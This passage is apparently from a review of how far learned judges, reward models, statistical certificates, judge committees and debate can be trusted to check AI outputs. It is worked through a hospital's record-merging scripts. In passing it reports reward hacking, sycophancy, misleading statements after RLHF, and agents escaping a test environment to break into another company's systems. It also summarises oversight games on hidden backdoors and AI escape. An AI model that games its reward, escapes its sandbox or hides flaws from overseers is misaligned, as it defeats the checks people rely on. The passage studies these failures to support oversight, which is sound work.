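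Other studies support the general pattern. In *RLHS* (2025), people used AI shopping assistants and rated them. When an assistant had been trained on immediate ratings, users' ratings did not correlate significantly with how well it had served them. They did when an assistant had been trained on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of top satisfaction ratings to more than 80%, while unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common.

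The problem can also begin with the preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that, even in an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training can make a model more inclined to agree with its users. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, optimisation produces more agreement if, roughly, the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than its answers that do not.

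### Reward hacking in frontier training

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. Most early cases were specific to one environment, such as a boat in a computer game that went in circles hitting the same target. The cases that developers saw in frontier models in 2025 and 2026 were more worrying because the models had learned habits that carried over to new tasks. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to a task they could not complete with the files they had.

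Much of this training uses automatic checks of the final answer alone, so a stolen answer gets the same reward as an honest one. A learned judge that read the agents' steps would probably have flagged the break-in, which was obvious. Adding such a judge to the reward is sensible, but the agents are then trained against it too, so the argument from the start of this section also applies to the judge.

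### Penalties and fresh labels

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting model. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings. Ono and colleagues found that some penalty was still necessary, since quality collapsed when they made it very small. Stopping at the right moment requires knowing where true quality peaks, which can't be determined from the reward model's score because the score keeps rising after the peak.

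Developers can also retrain the judge on the generator's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning law implies if developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and retrain the judge before each one:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain from k stages is βd log k. With β = 0.25, d = 2 and four stages, that comes to about 0.69. This figure is derived, not measured. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Retraining also does not reduce the ordinary random error that inflates high scores. Each stage produces a new generator, so an error rate measured on the previous one no longer applies.

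Fresh labels help only if the people giving them can still tell good outputs from bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve fluent plans without much scrutiny, developers treat the approvals as successes, and the system learns to produce plans that are easy to skim. The paper argues for this loop without measuring it, but the results on programs make it plausible.

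### Optimising for the worst case

A more cautious approach is to assume that the score is only loosely related to true quality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the score and the true reward have a correlation of r on the behaviour of a trusted reference system. Many possible true rewards fit that description, so their method trains the system to do as well as possible under the one that gives it the lowest reward.

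They prove a lower bound on the improvement over the reference system. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward,

improvement ≥ r × S − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − S²)

where S is the new system's average score, in standard deviations above the reference system's average, and χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of how far its behaviour has moved. If r = 0.8, S = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If χ² rises to 5 while the score stays the same, the bound becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the system may be worse than the one it replaced.

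Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a system always does something that the reference does 1 time in 100,000, the KL divergence is 11.5 and the χ² divergence is 99,999. Even if that behaviour scored 5 standard deviations above average, the bound would be about −186, so a system trained this way would normally avoid it.

The guarantee holds only if the new system never does anything that the reference system never does, and the true reward has the assumed correlation with the score. The second condition is hard to verify without trusted labels. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised distance from the reference system. Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

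### What SignCert-PO certifies

In SignCert-PO, the method Ono and colleagues propose, "certified" has a narrow meaning. In the kind of reinforcement learning they study, the generator writes several responses to each prompt, and the *advantage* of a response is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the sign is wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

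The method calculates how easily each sign could flip. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer multiplies these by a list of weights and adds them up. For each response, the *certified sign-preservation radius* is

Δ = |advantage| / (distance between the response's features and the group's average features)

This radius certifies that the sign of the advantage stays the same if the final layer's weights move by less than Δ in any direction, with the rest of the reward model and the group of responses held fixed. It doesn't certify that the sign is correct, that the response is good or that the trained generator will be safe. A reward model that is firmly and consistently wrong about a response can still give it a large radius.

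Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features are 3 and 0.5 away from the group's average. Dividing advantage by distance gives radii (Δ) of 0.2 and 1.2. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the weight change the developer wants to guard against. If ε is 0.3, the multiplier for the first response is −0.5, so training now discourages it. The multiplier for the second is 0.75, so training still reinforces it, though less strongly.

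As a training method, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons with other methods, including one that uses several reward models. The biggest improvement was in summarising posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, where it won 60% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 21% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 47% for the next best method. With a different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it won 66%, while a rival method won 78%. The reward model's accuracy stayed around 60% instead of falling towards 50%. That helps with training, but 60% is far too low for approving merge scripts.

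Responses with a larger radius also agreed with the gold model more often, so the radius is some guide to reliability in practice, even though the theorem does not guarantee this. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model. A hospital could copy that step only if it already had a trustworthy way to tell good scripts from bad ones.

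## Statistical certificates built on an imperfect judge

The hospital's experienced staff can tell good merge scripts from bad ones fairly reliably by checking them against the patients' files, but this is slow, so they can check only a sample. A statistician can use their labels to measure how often a judge errs, and the hospital can then allow for those errors when it uses the judge on thousands of other scripts. This is the strongest case for learned judges as certifiers, because the judge can be wrong as long as the hospital knows how often.

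### Testing without a judge

Suppose reviewers check n scripts, drawn independently from those the agent writes, and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limit of 1% for the 300 clean checks described earlier, and 0.1% for 3,000 clean checks. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the reviewers find one failure, and about 6.3/n if they find two.

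The rule requires no knowledge of how the agent works, but it takes a lot of reviewer time. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each script needs 250 hours to check 3,000 of them, and has to start again when the developer releases a new version of the agent.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from a judge. The aim is to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit α, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that is not. Their method uses the human labels to estimate two properties of the judge:

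- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad outputs that the judge flags;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of good outputs that the judge also flags.

If the true failure rate is R, the judge flags a share FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R of all outputs. A model exactly at the limit would therefore have this share of its outputs flagged:

α' = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose the hospital tolerates up to 5% bad scripts. Reviewers label 1,000 scripts and find 50 bad ones, the number expected from an agent exactly at the limit. The judge flags 90% of the bad scripts and 10% of the good ones, so α' = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%.

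The hospital can't simply approve any agent with fewer than 14% of its scripts flagged, because all these figures are estimates. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for this:

threshold = α' − 1.645 × √( α'(1 − α')/J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/B + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/G )

J is the number of judge-labelled outputs, and B and G are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-labelled set. The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model. With 10,000 judge labels, the threshold is about 12.3%. The judge flags an average of 12.3% of outputs from an agent with a true failure rate of about 2.9%, so that agent has an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1.9%.

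### When the human labels do better alone

The reviewers' 1,000 labels could also support a direct test, in which the hospital ignores the judge and looks at how many of those scripts failed. A third option, available only in theory, is to know the judge's error rates exactly. Applying the formulas from Feng and colleagues to all three gives the following thresholds:

| Evidence | Share flagged or failed must be below | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
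|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge labels | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 judge labels, with the judge's error rates known exactly | 13.4% | 4.3% |

All three tests have the same 5% risk of certifying an agent at the limit, so the best test is the one that fails the fewest good agents. In this example, adding the judge makes the test worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which the hospital must estimate from the human labels, so even unlimited judge labels would raise the last figure only from 2.9% to about 3.0%.

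The difference between the second and third rows is an example of what Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap", which is how much worse a test performs when it has to estimate the judge's error rates. They prove that, when the judge-labelled set is large, a test with estimated rates always refuses more good models than one with known rates. They also derive when a judge is worth using. If an agent's true failure rate is 3% and a judge catches 90% of the bad scripts, the judge is worth using only if it flags fewer than about 1.7% of the good ones.

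Rare failures make the problem much worse. Suppose the hospital lowers its limit to 0.1%, which seems reasonable for mixing up patients. The same judge would flag 10% of a perfect agent's scripts and 10.08% of the scripts from an agent at the limit. With 1,000 human labels, an agent would pass only if the judge flagged less than about 8.4% of its scripts, so even a perfect agent would nearly always fail. Giving a perfect agent an even chance of passing would take about 380,000 human labels, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000 labels with no failures. A judge for rare failures therefore needs a very low false positive rate, even if it already catches most of the failures.

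### What the experiments showed

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tested small language models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, whose answers people had labelled as safe or unsafe. They repeated each test 1,000 times with fresh samples. The rate of wrong certification stayed at about 5% or below throughout. The judge-assisted test certified more good models than the direct test when the judge was accurate, and fewer when it was not. In a simulation where the judge caught 95% of failures but also flagged half of the good outputs, the extra labels did not help.

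In one example, a classifier received a false certificate although it was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the 30% limit. In a sample of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge flagged as wrong 53% of those the classifier had got right, which raised the threshold enough for the classifier to pass. A sample this small can be very misleading about a judge. Three other samples of 25 from the same dataset put its false positive rate at 0%, 8% and 16%.

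Feng and colleagues also claim "finite-sample" control of false certification, which is somewhat stronger than what their theorem proves. The theorem limits the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, including the number of known failures. They acknowledge that their approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

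### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's verdicts on the large set, then corrects that average by the judge's average error on the human-labelled set. In these experiments it usually certified more good models than Feng and colleagues' method, though fewer than a test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues still prefer to estimate the two error rates separately because the user can then see what is wrong with the judge.

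Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much any such correction could save. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the human and judge verdicts. With unlimited judge labels, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the hospital's example, ρ² is about 0.25 at a failure rate of 5%, so 1,000 human labels are worth at most about 1,340. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the multiplier cannot exceed 2. In their experiments on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, savings greater than this were rare, and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

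This is a serious limit for evaluating the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. It would not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the generator, for example because the judge can run the merge script on a copy of the database and compare the results. The limit also applies only to the savings, and halving the hospital's reviewing costs might still be worthwhile.

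Dorner and colleagues also show that a high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge's estimates are right. When most scripts are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the reviewers most of the time but estimates the failure rate as zero. In general, a judge that agrees with people a fraction r of the time can misestimate the failure rate by as much as 1 − r.

### Certifying the judge

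A different approach is to certify the judge's own error rate. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for guardrail models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They adapt each model to a new safety policy by training a small add-on, called an adaptor, while the original weights stay fixed. The certificate is a 95%-confidence upper bound on how often the adapted judge misclassifies the outputs of one fixed generator. It does not bound how often the generator produces unsafe outputs.

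Unusually, Lamb and colleagues use the same labelled examples to train the judge and to certify it. A model's error on its training examples normally reveals little, since a flexible model can memorise them. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, corrects for this by adding a penalty for the complexity of what the model learned. If the adaptor's description is b bits long, there are at most 2^b adaptors of that length, and with enough examples it is unlikely that any of them looks much better than it is. One of the simpler versions of the bound is

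true error ≤ training error + √( (b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n )

where n is the number of labelled examples. With 792 examples, a 100-bit adaptor adds about 21 percentage points to the training error. With 300,567 examples, it adds only 1.1 points. A standard adaptor of 800,000 bits would add 96 points even with the larger set, so its bound would be useless.

Lamb and colleagues use a slightly tighter formula and an extremely compact adaptor, which they call LoRA-GT. It stores its few numbers coarsely and shares one scaling factor across the whole network. In one configuration, sharing the factor cut the storage for the weights and scaling factors from 576 bits to 80. These are the resulting bounds on the judges' error rates:

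| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.7% | 39.5% | 36.1% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% | 30.5% | 29.8% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 18.6% | 32.2% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17.4% | 22.6% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 16.9% |

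On BeaverTails, the bounds were less than 2 points above the error rates measured on separate test data, and on Egida they were 19 to 24 points above. Standard adaptors had a bound of 100% in every case, although they usually made fewer mistakes than the compact adaptors. On BeaverTails, their error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 points lower.

These guarantees about learned judges are real but too weak for the hospital. They also combine wrong approvals and false alarms into one error rate, so if only 5% of scripts are bad, even the best bound in the table could not rule out a judge that approves everything.

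The hospital could instead set aside some labelled examples and measure the judge's error on those. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave a tighter bound once they held out about 10% of the data on the two smallest benchmarks, or about 1% on Aegis. Their method is most useful when labels are so scarce that the developer needs all of them for training.

### Guarantees for selected outputs

Conformal methods use labelled examples to decide which outputs to approve. Suppose the hospital has 99 scripts it knows are bad, and sets the pass mark at their fifth-highest score. If the next bad script comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the mark. That chance is the same however poor the judge is, though a poor judge will also reject most of the good scripts.

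The hospital may care more about how many of the approved scripts are bad. *Conformal Alignment* trains a predictor on outputs with trusted labels and uses such data to choose a cut-off. On average, a prescribed fraction of the outputs above the cut-off meet the requirement. The method has been applied to answering questions and writing radiology reports.

Both guarantees are averages over repeated use, including over the random choice of labelled examples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explicitly accepts an average guarantee to save computation in another setting, checking whether small malicious changes to an input could flip a classifier's prediction. It replaces a sound but computationally demanding certificate with one that needs less computation but may give false approvals, and it limits the average rate of false approvals.

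Domain certification offers a guarantee for every possible input, including malicious ones. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, build on an algorithm called VALID, which restricts a general chatbot to one subject, such as medicine. It uses a second, smaller "guide" model that gives high probability to text about that subject and low probability to other text. The algorithm works as follows:

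1. The chatbot writes a response y to the user's input x.
2. The algorithm compares L(y|x), the chatbot's probability of writing y, with G(y), the probability that the guide assigns to y without seeing the input.
3. It releases y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the length of y in tokens (short pieces of text) and k is a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

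The probability that the system releases y is therefore at most 2^(kN) × T × G(y), whatever the user types. Suppose a forbidden response has 20 tokens and the guide gives it a probability of 2^(−160). With k = 5 and one attempt, the bound is 2^(100 − 160) = 2^(−60), which is less than one in a billion billion.

Unlike the other statistical methods, this bound requires no random sample of users. But it applies to each forbidden response separately, and a language model can phrase the same bad advice in so many ways that their small probabilities may add up. The bound also depends on the guide giving bad responses a low probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guide trained on limited data may fail to distinguish a correct answer from a misleading one in the same style. They report tighter bounds when they start from a pretrained guide and also train it on examples of text to reject.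 Even so, the guide might give a high probability to a script that merges the wrong two patients' records, because the script would look like ordinary hospital code.

### What the guarantees assume

Apart from domain certification, these methods depend on trusted labels, and reviewers' mistakes carry over into the certificate. If reviewers overlook half of all bad scripts, an agent that fails 5.8% of the time appears to fail 2.9% of the time. Such a high miss rate is realistic. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the student reviewers approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model had learned to pass simple tests.

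The samples must also be independent. If a hospital checks 300 merges that came from ten scripts, and a faulty script gets all its merges wrong, the hospital has in effect tested only ten scripts. Finding no errors then supports an upper limit of about 26% on the share of faulty scripts, far above the 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 independent trials. Feng and colleagues advise selecting the judge on data separate from the human-labelled set, because the judge that scores best on that set may have been lucky. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an inadequate system will pass. If a developer submits 14 inadequate versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one will more likely than not get a certificate.

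Even with good labels and independent samples, the judge's error rates can change with the mix of cases. Suppose the judge catches 95% of ordinary bad merges but only 45% of those that combine the records of twins. If twins account for a tenth of the failures in the human-labelled set, the overall true positive rate is 90%. If they account for half of the failures in the larger set, it falls to 70%. In the hospital's example, the chance of certifying an agent at the 5% limit would then rise from 5% to about 26%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of output. This helps if the hospital knows which kinds matter and has enough labelled failures of each.

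The generator must stay the same too. Lamb and colleagues state that a change to its weights, instructions, sampling method or prompts requires a new calculation with newly labelled outputs. Training the generator against the judge makes the problem worse, because it favours outputs that the judge overrates. The hospital would also need a way to detect such changes, because updating the generator does not alter the old certificate.

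### When the labels come from another model

Because human labels are expensive, a developer may be tempted to use a learned judge's labels as the "trusted" ones. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, analyses methods that train systems to satisfy a safety constraint with high probability. It finds that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that break the statistical assumptions behind the guarantee, so a system may appear certified while violating the constraint. The paper also derives sufficient conditions for recovering a valid certificate.

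Suppose the developer trains the script-writing agent with a judge that approves every merge of twins' records, and then uses the same judge to label the test set. The agent may have learned to make these merges, and the test will count all of them as correct. With 30,000 such labels and no recorded failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate, but the true rate could be many times higher. More labels from the same judge would lower the limit without making it more accurate.

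A sensible precaution is to keep the agent's training, the choice of judge and the final test separate, and to have people label a fresh random sample for the test. The developer can still use a judge to label the larger set, as Feng and colleagues do, because the human labels show roughly how often the judge errs.

### Why an average does not certify one output

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the agent's failure rate is 2.9%. If the hospital runs only the scripts the judge approves, about 0.33% of those will be bad, or 1 in 300. This is a useful improvement, and it may be all the hospital needs for reversible mistakes. Insurers and manufacturers make many reasonable decisions based on such averages.

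However, the hospital cannot tell from this figure which script is bad. The figure also depends on which group of scripts the hospital considers. Suppose 20% of the scripts that handle twins' records are bad, and the judge catches 45% of those while flagging 10% of the good ones. About 13% of the approved scripts for twins are then bad. Each of these also belongs to the larger group of all approved scripts, so the hospital could put the chance that it is bad at either 0.33% or 13%. Narrower groups would be more relevant to the patients concerned, but the hospital would have fewer labelled examples of each, and none for a script unlike any its staff had checked.

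## Committees of judges

A hospital that does not trust one judge to approve its merge scripts could ask several and follow the majority. Courts and academic journals use similar arrangements, and some AI developers now grade outputs with panels of models. A committee can be much more reliable than its individual members, but only if the members tend to make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

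The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question and has two premises:

1. Each judge is right more than half the time.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If both premises hold and the judges are equally accurate, the majority becomes more reliable as the committee grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. Suppose nine judges are each right 68% of the time. The chance that at least five of them are right is

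Σ (i = 5 to 9) C(9, i) × 0.68^i × 0.32^(9 − i) ≈ 87%

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of nine. Three such judges would reach 76%, and 101 would exceed 99.9%.

If the first premise fails, voting makes errors more likely. The judge in the earlier example caught only 45% of the bad merges of twins' records, and a majority vote of nine independent judges like it would catch 38%. This can happen even when overall accuracy is high, because the premise has to hold for each kind of case.

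### The effective number of votes

The second premise is harder to satisfy. To measure how far two judges' errors overlap, a statistician can mark each judge's wrong answers 1 and right answers 0, then calculate the correlation between the two lists. This correlation, φ (phi), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Two judges who are each wrong on 32% of questions would both be wrong on about 10% if their errors were independent, but on about 19% if φ were 0.391.

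A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation into an *effective number of votes*, which is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the committee:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the mean correlation over all pairs. Nine judges have nine effective votes if φ is 0 and one if φ is 1. If φ is 0.391, they have 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6. A hundred judges would have 2.52 effective votes.

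The formula describes the random error in the judges' average and is only a rough guide to how often a majority is wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often every judge fails on the same case.

### Nine models from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The panel also judged 1,000 pairs of responses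 from the original RewardBench.

| Test | Effective votes (of 9) | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges were right about 68% of the time on MNLI, as in the example above. The prediction is higher than 87% mainly because MNLI has three possible answers. The wrong votes can split between two of them, so the right answer can win with only four votes.

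All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without labels lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

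Panels can be useful despite these results. On MNLI the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, and Kohli notes that earlier research favouring panels made this comparison. A hospital with no labelled scripts cannot tell which judge is best, so a panel protects it from choosing a poor one. If it had enough labels to identify the best judge, it could use that judge alone and avoid paying for the other eight.

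Some of the correlation could come from questions whose "right" answer is debatable. This can't explain all of it, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and Kohli cautions that errors may be more or less correlated in tasks such as reviewing code.

Panels of people did better. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of human labels and estimated that the effective number of votes was 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The comparison favours people, however, because the human majority also defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

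### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

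Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have fewer effective votes. Shared mistakes also distort grading, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

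The simplest committee is one model asked several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this in an audit of AI judges. With the smallest model, accuracy on deliberately tricky comparisons rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Committees that combined different families were also less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent.

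Judges can share a superficial bias as well. In the same audit, one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. If every judge on a committee prefers whichever answer comes first, the committee will too. Presenting the answers in both orders is a better remedy than adding judges.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families helps less than people hope. Suppose a hospital runs a script only if two judges both approve it. If the judges approve shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad scripts, the share that gets past both is

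p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors on bad scripts. If each judge approves 10% of bad scripts, 1% would get past both if their errors were independent. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these values, 4.2% and 3.3% of the bad scripts would get through. Choosing a second judge from another family is worth doing, but choosing a more accurate one may achieve more.

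The same researchers propose a way to detect some shared errors without labels. The hospital could ask each judge, in separate questions, whether two records belong to the same person and whether they belong to different people. A judge that answers yes to both contradicts itself, and if two judges do so on the same pair of records, both have accepted the same false statement. In tests with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could show without labels that at least 11% were. It can't detect a consistent mistake, such as two judges both treating a pair of twins as one person in their answers to both questions.

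### Ensembles of reward models

A committee of reward models, usually called an ensemble, combines its members' scores into one, typically by averaging. Developers hope that several models will be harder for a generator to exploit than one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in an early study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five small language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which determines a model's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each one into several reward models.

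In a test of choosing the best of several summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models that shared their initial training reached 87.3%, and an ensemble whose members were trained separately from the start reached 90%. Ensembles also made overoptimisation rarer in reinforcement learning.

Ensembles of reward models did not prevent reward hacking, because the models shared some preferences. About 8% of the answers in one training set contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the generator's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the generator was rewarded for quality. When it was rewarded for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors easier to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026)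 reports a similar failure in mathematics, where a generator's score from an ensemble kept rising late in training while its true accuracy fell.

Adding more reward models would not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, training on it approaches the best possible result if its members' errors cancel out on average. If the members share a bias, training instead approaches the result with the best biased score.

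Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect an error shared by all the judges from their scores alone. Each score is the true quality plus that judge's error, so if five judges all give a merge script 8 points, they may be right, or the script may deserve 3 and all of them may overrate it by 5. Disagreement between judges reveals only the part of the error that they do not share. Detecting the shared part requires outside evidence, such as trusted labels or the result of running the script.

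Their theorem also shows how much protection an ensemble offers against best-of-N sampling. If the errors are roughly normal and zero on average, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the top-scoring output is at most

σ × √( 2 × log N / n_eff )

where σ is the standard deviation of one judge's error. For the best of 1,000 outputs, the limit is 3.7σ with one judge and 1.2σ with nine independent ones. With nine judges whose errors are as correlated as in Kohli's MNLI test, it is 2.5σ. This is the same limit as for one judge choosing the best of 24, so the ensemble is a real improvement, but a developer can use it up by sampling more.

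In one experiment, an ensemble of five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Its choices were right 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's, on average. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that generated the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the exact numbers may not carry over to better models.

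### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. Because the debaters have opposing goals, they are less likely to make the same mistake without either pointing it out. If one says that a script for merging records is safe and the other disagrees, the second has to name a pair of records that the script would merge wrongly. The judge can then examine that pair without reading the whole script.

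*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original 2018 theoretical result that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

Real debaters do not play perfectly. A dishonest debater may present a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater cannot find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that later theoretical work has identified conditions under which some forms of debate remain sound despite such arguments.

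Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in debate and three other games. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11. These are their estimates for an overseer 400 points behind:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
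|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge that picks a side at random succeeds half the time. At this gap, hearing the debate barely helped the judge. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The estimates already assume the best available number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

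The same experiments gave more encouraging results for debate. More capable judges did better on one of the main question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them, perhaps because their opponents had improved too. This suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile even if the debaters are very persuasive. On another question set, the judge's ability made little difference. Engels and colleagues note that they extrapolated from simplified games, told the models to be deceptive, and did not test debaters that cooperate to mislead the judge.

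The Backdoor Code game most closely resembles checking a merge script. More capable models won it more often, mainly because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the overseer. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, so the 10% figure is probably too pessimistic for a hospital with a competent programmer.

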